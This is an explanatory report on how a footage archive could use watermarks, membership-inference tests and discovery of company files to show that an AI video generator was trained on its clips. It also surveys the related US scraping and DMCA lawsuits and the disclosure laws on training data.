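The formula approximates the distribution of detections with a smooth bell curve, so it slightly underestimates the number of clips needed. An exact calculation for 2,400 clips sets the threshold at 41 detections and gives a power of about 86%. To reach 90%, the archive needs about 2,700 clips.

Smaller differences require far more clips. If the suspect's rate is 1.5%, the formula gives about 8,600 clips, and if it is 1.1%, about 195,000. These numbers hold only if the clips are independent. A hundred clips from the same prompt may be very similar, so the archive should use many different prompts.

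### Why the background rate depends on the generator

The threshold of 41 detections keeps the chance of wrongly accusing an innocent company at 0.1% only if the background rate is 1%. If the company's generator triggers the detector 1.2% of the time, that chance rises to nearly 2%. If the background rate is 2%, the chance is about 86%.

Such differences are quite plausible. A decoder can leave faint regular patterns in its output, the company may add its own watermark, and one generator may produce more dark or static scenes than another. A rate the archive measured on camera footage won't account for these effects.

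Ho and colleagues, who designed SpectralCanary, say that an owner should set the threshold using independent models representative of the suspect. In one experiment, they fixed a threshold for each type of image generator and judged new models from 30 images each. They classified 94.8% of models correctly on average. But when images were randomly cropped, mirrored or recoloured during training, accuracy for Stable Diffusion 3.5 was only 58.5%, little better than guessing. Individual images from the marked models were still fairly easy to detect in that setting, so the altered training had probably shifted the scores and made the old threshold unsuitable.

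The archive could measure the background rate on a version of the company's generator from before the marked release. It could also fine-tune an open generator that has a similar autoencoder, using the unmarked controls, and measure the rate on that. Either measurement has its own random error, which the earlier formula left out. To distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 2% with the same error rates as before, the archive would need about 5,600 clips from each generator.

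The rank test largely avoids this problem, because the decoys show how strongly an unused key matches the suspect's own clips. The archive should use the rank test whenever its watermark has a key or a random payload. The background rate is then useful mainly for planning how many clips to generate.

### Dilution

If the company trained on ten million hours of video, the archive's 1,000 marked hours were 0.01% of the total. Suppose the generator puts the mark into 0.01% of its clips and the detector finds it every time. With a background rate of 1%, the detection rate would rise only to about 1.01%, and the archive would need roughly 19 million clips to establish the difference.

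A stricter detector would help much more if the mark appeared at full strength. At a background rate of one in a million, the archive could generate about 39,000 clips and require two detections, which would give 90% power and a false positive rate below 0.001. But a learned mark is more likely to be faint, and a strict detector would miss it.

Well-chosen prompts can also offset the dilution. If the archive supplied 1% of the company's footage of elephants at waterholes, and 1% of the clips generated from prompts for such scenes carry the mark, the detection rate rises from 1% to about 2%. This brings the number of clips needed back to a few thousand. The archive should choose these prompts from its own catalogue before testing, rather than try hundreds and keep those that seem to work.

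### What two studies of marked text found

Researchers have measured dilution more thoroughly for language models than for video. In July 2026, Kirchenbauer and colleagues published tests on 1,500 documents about fictional events. They used a language model to reword the documents to favour words from a list determined by a secret key. They then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on about 10.5 billion tokens each. The marked share of the training data ranged from 0.005%, when each marked document appeared once, to 0.077%, when each appeared 16 times.

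The researchers looked for the mark by feeding the marked documents to the model and checking whether its next-word predictions favoured the key's list. When a model had seen the documents only once, the results were no different from those for models trained on the unmarked versions. The test separated the two groups clearly only when a model had trained from scratch and had seen the documents eight or 16 times. It worked much less well when the researchers continued training an existing model.

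Tests based on *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts a document, were nearly perfect at every level of exposure. This result is rough because Kirchenbauer's team had only two marked and two clean trials for each training schedule, but a separate set of fine-tuning experiments with many more trials showed the same pattern. At the lowest exposure, where marked text made up about 0.05% of the training data, the watermark test ranked a trained model above an untrained one 57% of the time, compared with 98% for the simplest loss test.

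The loss tests, however, needed the model's loss on each document, plus either comparable documents the model had never seen or other models for reference. They also gave no p-value of their own, so the objection by Zhang and colleagues still applies to them outside the laboratory. The watermark test is less sensitive, but the key provides its false positive rate.

Two months earlier, Huang and colleagues had published a method that needs only a model's written answers. They choose 250 pairs of common words at random as a key, then use a language model to edit a dataset so that the two words in each pair appear together more often. They later ask the suspect model 20,000 times to write a question and answer, and check whether the chosen pairs appear together more often than unchosen pairs. Because the key is random, they can calculate the p-value exactly. They tested 1,000 random keys on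 each of two models that had not trained on marked text, and the false positive rate generally stayed below the stated level.

Fine-tuning four models on each of three marked datasets gave a median p-value below 0.01 in all 12 cases. For one of the models, 5,000 answers were enough to reach that level. One dataset was then diluted with research abstracts. The table gives the median p-value over five keys.

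| Model | 3.3% marked | 1.6% marked | 0.7% marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.044 | 0.265 | 0.178 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.014 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.191 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.048 |

The two larger models retained some evidence of the mark when marked material made up 0.7% of the training data, but that is 70 times the archive's 0.01% share of a ten-million-hour collection. Huang and colleagues didn't test the method on a model's initial training.

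### What carries over to video

The statistical test, with its random key, unused decoys and fixed prompt, works the same way for clips as for sentences, because the p-value depends on how the key was drawn and not on the medium. A model probably learns the mark better if it is exposed to it repeatedly, and if it trains on it from the start rather than only late in training. The archive can't control how often the company trains on a clip, but using the same pattern in many clips exposes the generator to the mark repeatedly.

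The sensitivity figures for language models don't apply to video generators. A language model receives the exact words of a marked document, whereas a video generator receives a video's mark only after the video has been recompressed, resized and passed through an autoencoder. Kirchenbauer's test also used the model's predictions for the marked documents themselves. The closest equivalent for video is to add noise to a marked clip and measure how the model removes it, which public services don't normally allow. Huang's method is closer to what an ordinary customer of a video service can do, but collecting 20,000 video clips costs far more than collecting 20,000 short answers.

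### VidLeaks and other tests that need no mark

If the archive had already released its footage without watermarks, it would have to rely on methods such as VidLeaks, which Wang and colleagues published in January 2026. Their software captions a video, gives the caption to the generator several times and computes two scores. One measures how closely the generated frames resemble the most similar key frames in the original. The other measures how consistently the generated scenes develop from one attempt to the next. A generator that trained on the video should score higher on both.

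The table shows how often VidLeaks ranked a video from the generator's training set above one it wasn't trained on, where guessing gives 50%. In the strictest setting, the investigator has only the generator's output. In the easiest, the investigator also has about 1,000 other videos with labels showing whether the generator trained on them. The last column gives results for a "blind" classifier that used only the videos and never queried the generator.

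| Generator | Output only | Share detected at a 1% false positive rate, output only | With labelled videos | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 82.9% | 12.6% | 93.5% | 68.4% |
| Mira | 77.7% | 5.1% | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| InstructVideo | 97.0% | 62.3% | 98.0% | 75.3% |

The blind classifier did well because the training videos and the outside videos came from different collections. Any difference between the collections, such as in picture quality or subject, could therefore be mistaken for evidence of training. For Mira, the blind classifier even beat the output-only version of VidLeaks.

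Wang and colleagues reply that the differences between collections don't match their results. The blind classifier did best on Mira, where VidLeaks did worst, and at a 1% false positive rate the classifier caught at most 7% of training videos. The differences are therefore unlikely to explain all of VidLeaks' results. But a generator can also learn the style of a whole collection. AnimateDiff and InstructVideo trained on WebVid, whose clips carry Shutterstock's logo. A generator that had learned the logo might produce frames resembling any WebVid clip, including clips it hadn't trained on. Testing WebVid clips from inside and outside the training set would show whether VidLeaks detects training on particular clips or only the style of the collection.

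VidLeaks' results with different captions raise a similar doubt. With labelled videos, it scored 89.1% for AnimateDiff using the captions from the training data, but 93.5% and 98.1% using new captions from two AI models. If the method detected memory of a particular video and its caption, the original caption should arguably have worked at least as well. The researchers suggest that the new captions were more detailed and so brought out more of what the generator had learned.

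Results from image generators suggest how well such tests might work in a fairer comparison. *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* (Cha, Murata and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds noise to an image and checks whether a different caption would help the model remove it. Other captions should help less for images that the model trained on. The method ranked training images above outside ones 90–95% of the time for fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. It did so only 60% of the time for the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the outside images were chosen so that their captions fitted as well as those of the training images. At a 5% false positive rate, it detected only 10% of the training images. The method also needs the model's noise estimates, which an ordinary customer doesn't receive.

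In April 2026, Song and colleagues published a test for models that describe video in words. They ask the model to describe a video once with no randomness and once at a temperature of 0.8, and measure how much further the second answer is from a reference description. They expect a larger difference for training videos, because the model's preferred answer is closer to what it learned. A classifier combines this difference with the video's length and amount of motion.

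Song's team tested the method on one model, LLaVA-Video-7B, using 350 training videos and 350 others. The best classifier ranked a training video above an outside one 68% of the time and labelled 63% of videos correctly. The two groups again came from different collections. The team matched the videos' lengths but acknowledges that subject and caption style may still have differed. Two of the classifier's six inputs, motion and length, don't depend on the model's answers, and the team reports no comparison with a blind classifier, which would ignore those answers entirely. Differences between the collections, rather than training, may therefore explain part of the result.

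### What a negative result leaves open

Suppose the archive generates 2,400 clips and the detector flags 24, exactly the expected background. With 95% confidence, the generator's detection rate is below about 1.4%. This rules out a mark the detector can find in 1% of the generator's clips, but not one it can find in only 0.01%.

The company could also have trained on the footage without leaving a detectable mark. The autoencoder or the generator may have lost the mark, the prompts may have missed the relevant scenes, or later training may have weakened the trace. In the OLMo 2 experiment, documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted early in the training stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by its end. But 89% of the average effect remaining after that stage survived the fine-tuning that turned the model into an assistant, so later training doesn't always remove much.

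A negative result is stronger evidence when the test has more power. Suppose the archive initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the company used its footage. If the test detects only 5% of generators trained on such footage, a negative result lowers that chance to about 49%. If it detects 90%, a negative result lowers it to about 9%. The archive can estimate the power by fine-tuning an open generator on diluted marked footage and running the same test. Without such an estimate, it shouldn't present a negative result as evidence that the company didn't use the footage.

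### How a positive result can arise indirectly

A valid positive result shows that the archive's mark influenced the generator, but not how the company obtained the elephant film. A repost carries the same mark as the original, and the company may have collected a repost or bought one from a supplier.

Tests that don't use a watermark have more trouble with copies. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied news stories that appear on several sites with small changes. They trained language models on some versions of a story and then tested for a version they had left out. A test with a nominal false positive rate of 1% wrongly reported the missing version as training data 99.7% of the time. The test correctly detected that the model had been trained on some version of the story, but not which one. Removing close duplicates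 before training didn't solve the problem, because less similar versions remained.

The company's generator could also learn the mark from the output of another generator that had learned it, even if the company never held the archive's footage. The Recipe watermark passed between pixel-space image generators in this way. The archive can test other generators that were available when the company was collecting data, but a positive result would show only that this route was possible. To find out how the mark reached the company's generator, the archive would need the company's files or its records of where the training data came from.

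## Searching a developer's files for marked clips

If the company still has the clips it collected, the archive can search those files for its mark, which is what watermark detectors were built to do. The company's copy of the elephant film has been recompressed, resized and perhaps cropped, and designers train and test watermarks against these changes. The search doesn't depend on a model having learned the mark. The rest of the collection doesn't dilute the mark either, because the detector examines each file separately. One good match can show that the company held a copy, whereas a test on the generator's output may need thousands of clips and still find nothing.

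The archive's expert should ask for the earliest version of each file. Original downloads preserve the watermark best and include clips that the company's filters later discarded. The clips prepared for training are smaller and shorter, so the detector will miss more of them, but they are better evidence of use. The best evidence would be a match in a file listed in the company's training records.

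### When the clips are gone

Video takes up a lot of storage, so a company may delete the clips and keep only their latents. The expert can decode the latents with the company's decoder and run the detector on the result. The archive tried encoding and decoding marked clips before release, so it will have a rough idea of how likely the mark is to survive. If the mark doesn't survive, the expert can encode the archive's originals with the company's encoder and look for nearly identical latents. A match would reveal a copy, but not which released copy it came from.

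If the latents are gone too, the company may still have web addresses, download dates, captions or the fingerprints it used to remove duplicates. Even without a watermark, an address can show that the company listed or downloaded the elephant film. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence, so the archive should write to the company early.

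Someone could also remove the mark deliberately. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a proof that software can erase invisible pixel-level watermarks by adding noise to an image and then reconstructing it. A search using the archive's fingerprints might still find such a copy.

A court may allow the expert to examine only a sample. If the archive's 1,000 marked hours are 0.01% of the collection, a random sample of 30,000 clips has a 95% chance of including at least one marked clip. If the detector finds only 80% of marked clips, the expert needs a sample of about 37,500 for the same chance of detecting one. The sample must be random, since a company that picked the files could leave out the wildlife footage.

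### False hits in 100 million clips

A detector that wrongly reports a mark in one clip per million sounds reliable. In a collection of 100 million clips with none of the archive's footage, it would still report about 100. The archive therefore has to set its threshold by the size of the collection:

false positive rate per clip = acceptable number of false hits / number of clips

For a search of 100 million clips to produce at most 0.01 false hits on average, the false-hit rate per clip must be at most one in ten billion. The table shows what this requires with a random 96-bit payload. The last two columns give the share of marked clips that would pass if bit errors were independent.

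| Matching bits required | Expected false hits | Found at 80% bit accuracy | Found at 90% bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 49 | 91% | nearly 100% |
| 75 | 1.4 | 73% | nearly 100% |
| 79 | 0.005 | 34% | 99% |

Requiring seven more matching bits nearly eliminates the false hits, but it makes the detector miss most of the badly damaged copies. If 20 customers each received a different payload, each clip has 20 chances to match by luck, and the required number of matching bits rises to 81.

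The archive can avoid most of this trade-off by searching in two steps. It first requires 72 bits and accepts that about 49 hits will be false. It then compares every hit with its original footage. A false hit will usually be an unrelated video that matches nothing in the archive. If a hit is a real copy, the expert can find the original shot, line the two up and subtract the original before reading the mark again.

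A matching picture doesn't confirm the payload, because the company might have an unmarked copy of the same shot. But requiring a picture match leaves far fewer clips that could match the payload by luck. If the collection held 50,000 unmarked shots from the archive, the chance that any of them matched 72 bits by luck would be about 2%.

Near-identical clips could still produce many false hits at once, so the expert should also count the hits for decoy payloads. This takes little extra work, since the slow step, extracting the bits, is already done. If the decoys average 50 hits and the real payload gets 20,000, coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

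### Finding copies without a mark

Content fingerprints can search the same files, even for footage that never carried a mark, but their false matches increase faster. At 7.5 seconds a shot, the archive has about 480,000 shots, and the software may have to compare each of the company's 100 million clips with every shot, for a total of 48 trillion comparisons. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend a false match rate of one in ten million or lower per comparison for a service that holds millions of items. At one in ten million, the search would produce about 4.8 million false matches.

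At the same rate, the best image fingerprints in the benchmark found 75.5% of altered copies, and the best one licensed for commercial use found 65.0%. Near-copies in a product catalogue caused most of the false matches. Wildlife footage could have the same problem, since tourists film the same elephants at the same waterhole.

Kazempourradi and colleagues also tried both methods on the same altered files. Watermarks, when tested for the expected payload, identified more of the video copies, while fingerprints identified more of the audio copies. For images, at least one method succeeded on 69% of copies. The methods failed on different files, so the archive has good reason to use both. If every shot has its own payload, the archive can use a fingerprint to find the shot a clip probably came from, then check the clip for only that shot's payload.

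### Which copy the company had

The archive needs to put a different payload in each released copy to learn which one the company had. The simplest way is to mark and encode the whole film separately for each recipient, which is manageable for 20 broadcasters but expensive for thousands of viewers.

Streaming services often use the *A/B segment method* instead. Software cuts the film into short segments, say six seconds each, and encodes every segment twice, once with mark A and once with mark B. The server then gives each recipient a different sequence, such as A-B-B-A. This only doubles the storage, however many recipients there are. A one-minute film has ten segments, which allows 1,024 possible sequences.

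Preparation for training makes the sequence harder to read, because a shot of seven or eight seconds overlaps only two or three segments and so gives at most three letters. With random sequences, each letter rules out about half of the wrong recipients. If there are 20 recipients, ten letters leave an average of 0.02 wrong ones, so about five shots from the same copy may be enough. The archive first has to match each shot to its place in the original film.

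The method also depends on the archive controlling how the film is delivered. On its own website, the archive could give every account a different sequence and learn which account downloaded the film. A video platform generally gives all its viewers the same file, so a mark in that file can identify the platform but not the person who scraped the film.

### When recipients pool their copies

Two recipients who compare their copies will notice that some segments differ. They can then mix the segments so that the result matches neither sequence. With random sequences, this doesn't hide them very well. If *c* recipients mix their copies at random, each of them still matches, on average, a share of

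½ + 1/(2c)

of the segments, while an innocent recipient matches about half. In an hour of film, with 600 segments, each of two such recipients would match about 450. An innocent one would match about 300, with a typical error of 12. But if ten recipients pooled their copies, each would match only about 330, which an innocent recipient could reach by luck.

Careful mixing is more effective. Suppose three recipients combine their copies and, wherever the copies differ, keep the version that only one of them received. All three received the same version of a quarter of the segments, so the mix matches all of them there. In the other three quarters, it matches each recipient a third of the time. Each therefore matches ¼ + ¾ × ⅓ = ½ of the segments, the same as an innocent recipient.

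In 2003, the mathematician Gábor Tardos published a code that resists any such mixing by up to *c* recipients. For each segment it first draws a probability of version A, often close to 0 or 1, and then assigns A to each recipient with that probability. The recipients often all have the common version, which leaves them nothing to choose, and a match on a rare version counts for more. The original code needs roughly

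100 · c² · ln(1/ε) segments

where ε is the chance of accusing a given innocent recipient. For three recipients and a chance of one in a million, that is about 12,400 segments, or 21 hours of film. Later versions are considerably shorter.

A company might unintentionally mix copies from different sources. If its software removes duplicates and keeps the sharpest version, it could end up with one film from the archive's website and another from a broadcaster. The archive should therefore analyse each film separately before adding up the evidence.

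### A licensed delivery or a scraped one

Suppose the company says that it bought the elephant film from a broadcaster. If its files contain the broadcaster's payload, the mark supports that account, but if they contain the payload that the archive used only on YouTube, the purchase doesn't explain how the company got that copy. The company may have both copies, so the expert should keep searching after the first match.

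Neither result shows whether the company had permission. The broadcaster may have posted its copy online, where the company scraped it. A supplier may have sold the company the YouTube copy and falsely promised that the rights were clear. The company may also have had a licence for the film but downloaded the web version because it was convenient. Some uses may also be legal without a licence, for example under fair use in the United States or the EU's exceptions for text and data mining.

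The watermark identifies the copy, but the contract or the law determines what the company was allowed to do with it. The archive therefore needs a register that links each payload to a recipient, a delivery date and the licence terms, including whether they cover AI training.

### How an owner gets to see the files

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other during *discovery*. Access may be subject to conditions, such as the secure room in the ChatGPT litigation. Discovery can also reveal where and when a company trained its model, which Getty could not show in its case against Stability AI. But a court can dismiss a suit before much discovery takes place, so an owner usually needs a reason to suspect the company beforehand.

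Leaks have provided one. *Nvidia Sued for Scraping YouTube After 404 Media Investigation* (Cole, 2024) describes how the YouTube creator David Millette sued Nvidia after 404 Media reported that the company had scraped YouTube on a large scale to build its AI systems.

Published lists of videos are easier to check. Researchers often release a video dataset as a list of web addresses, without the footage, so a creator can search it for their own uploads. For example, the complaint in *Chmura v. Snap* (2026) alleges that at least one video from Nicole Chmura's travel channel appears in HD-VILA-100M, and that Snap used this dataset for training. A listing alone doesn't show that a company downloaded the video.

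Disclosure laws provide less detail. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required the makers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Makers of models released earlier have until August 2027. On the European Commission's template, they must name large public datasets and, for scraped material, list the top 10% of internet domains by volume (smaller companies can list fewer). A summary might name YouTube, but it wouldn't name the elephant film. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, but they don't give the archive a right to inspect the files.

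California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must post a general description of their datasets, including the sources or owners, whether the data contains copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. They don't have to list individual works.

Two bills in Congress would go further. The TRAIN Act, introduced in the Senate in July 2025, would let copyright owners obtain a subpoena for a developer's training records if they swear to a good-faith belief that the developer used their work. A response to the archive's mark in the generator's output could help support that belief. The CLEAR Act, from February 2026, would require developers to notify the US Copyright Office of the copyrighted works in their training data. Either bill will have to be reintroduced if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

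### The YouTube scraping suits

In 2026, the YouTube creators Ted Entertainment (which runs h3h3 Productions), Matt Fisher (a golf instructor) and Golfholics brought a series of suits against AI developers. Ted Entertainment's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against Snap, filed in January, alleges that Snap got around YouTube's technical protections to scrape millions of videos for AI training.

The creators rely on Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a work. They didn't bring an ordinary copyright claim, against which a company could argue fair use.

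Amazon's case shows how much can depend on identifying a dataset. Amazon had disclosed that it trained its video generator Nova Reel on sources including publicly available data and open-source datasets. The creators inferred that it must have used four particular datasets. Varona (2026) reports in *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'* that in June Amazon called the allegations "entirely speculative" because the creators had not linked it to those datasets. The creators then amended their complaint to name a different dataset, YT-Temporal-1B.

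In its July motion to dismiss the new complaint, Amazon (2026) argues instead that YouTube doesn't control access at all, because anyone can watch the videos for free without a password and the measures only hinder downloading. Amazon says Congress deliberately left bypassing copy controls out of this prohibition to protect fair use. It also says the creators themselves distinguish in their complaint between streaming a video, which YouTube allows, and keeping a permanent copy, which YouTube's measures impede. The creators treat bypassing those measures as a violation.

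Courts have been reluctant to settle that question early. In April, a New York court refused to dismiss a similar claim by record companies against the music generator Udio (Hellerstein, *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). According to the summary by Internet Cases, the court found it plausible that YouTube's measures control access, but said it needed a fuller factual record to classify them. An older appeal in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and neighbouring states, could produce a broader answer. It concerns whether a service that downloads YouTube videos violates the same rule (Van der Sar, *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*, 2025). Amazon's July brief lists the appeal as pending.

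Several of the creators' suits have passed this first stage:

- **Snap.** Judge André Birotte let the case proceed in August, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026).
- **ByteDance.** Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled against the company in early October, as reported in MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026). Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* adds that she found it plausible that ByteDance had harmed the creators and bypassed at least some of YouTube's protections.
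- **Apple.** Judge Richard Seeborg allowed the claim a week later, MediaPost reported.
- **Runway.** A New York federal judge refused to dismiss a proposed class action over scraped YouTube videos, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

A parallel case against OpenAI has a hearing scheduled for 17 December 2026, according to Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2026).

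None of these rulings establishes that a company scraped anything, because at this stage a judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and asks whether they add up to a plausible claim. That can take little proof. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) describes a case in which the plaintiffs linked an Nvidia language model to The Pile, a collection that included about 196,640 books. Nvidia replied that it had trained the model on other parts of The Pile, but the court still found the allegation adequate.

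### What a watermark hit would add

Finding a marked clip in a company's files would be much stronger evidence than an inference from a dataset's name. If the archive had put one payload only in its YouTube uploads, a match would show that the company held a copy that came from YouTube, directly or through a repost. That would largely answer an objection like Amazon's that the link is speculative. But the archive can't use this evidence in its first complaint unless it already has access to the files.

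The number of marked clips found could also matter, because US law allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. But the mark wouldn't show who downloaded a clip or with what software. Finding more clips also wouldn't settle whether YouTube's measures control access, which is partly a legal question.

A separate part of the DMCA, Section 1202, prohibits the intentional removal of *copyright management information*. This includes titles, the names of authors and owners, terms of use and other identifying information conveyed with a work (Crouch 2024, *Raw Story v. OpenAI*). The statute also lists identifying numbers, so the archive could argue that its payload qualifies. But a hit is poor evidence of removal, because it means the payload is still in the file.

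The hit could also help show that someone removed the credits, if the archive's name was in the credits of every copy it released with that payload and the company's copy has no credits. The archive would still have to show who removed them, because the credits may already have been missing from a repost when the company found it.

The archive would also have to prove what the company knew. The Second Circuit requires a plaintiff to show that the defendant knew the information had been removed without permission, and at least had reason to know that this would enable or hide infringement. In *McGucken v. Shutterstock, Inc*, a photographer's case described by the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, the same court rejected the removal claims because there was no evidence of the required knowledge or intent. A company that didn't know about a hidden mark can hardly have removed it intentionally.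 Internal messages about cutting off credits or erasing watermarks would help the archive far more than finding more marked clips.

Courts are still working out how these rules apply to AI training. In the OpenAI copyright litigation, Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2025) let the publisher Ziff Davis pursue its removal claims but dismissed its circumvention claim. On 4 December 2026, the Second Circuit revived the news site Raw Story's removal claim against OpenAI. According to Raw Story (2026), the court found that the site had plausibly established standing, meaning an injury that entitles it to sue, and told the lower court to let it amend its complaint. The court accepted the argument that OpenAI's alleged method, extracting the text of articles without their copyright information, involved unauthorised copying, but it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

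Another open question is whether the information must be missing from an identical copy of the work. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github* lists this as the issue in a case before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The plaintiffs, software developers, want to revive their claim that AI coding tools stripped such information from their code. *Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies face skeptical panel* (Miller and Robertson, 2026) reports that the judges were sceptical at the February hearing. Requiring an identical copy would probably hurt the archive less if the archive relied on a stored copy of its elephant film than if it relied on a generated clip, which only resembles the original.
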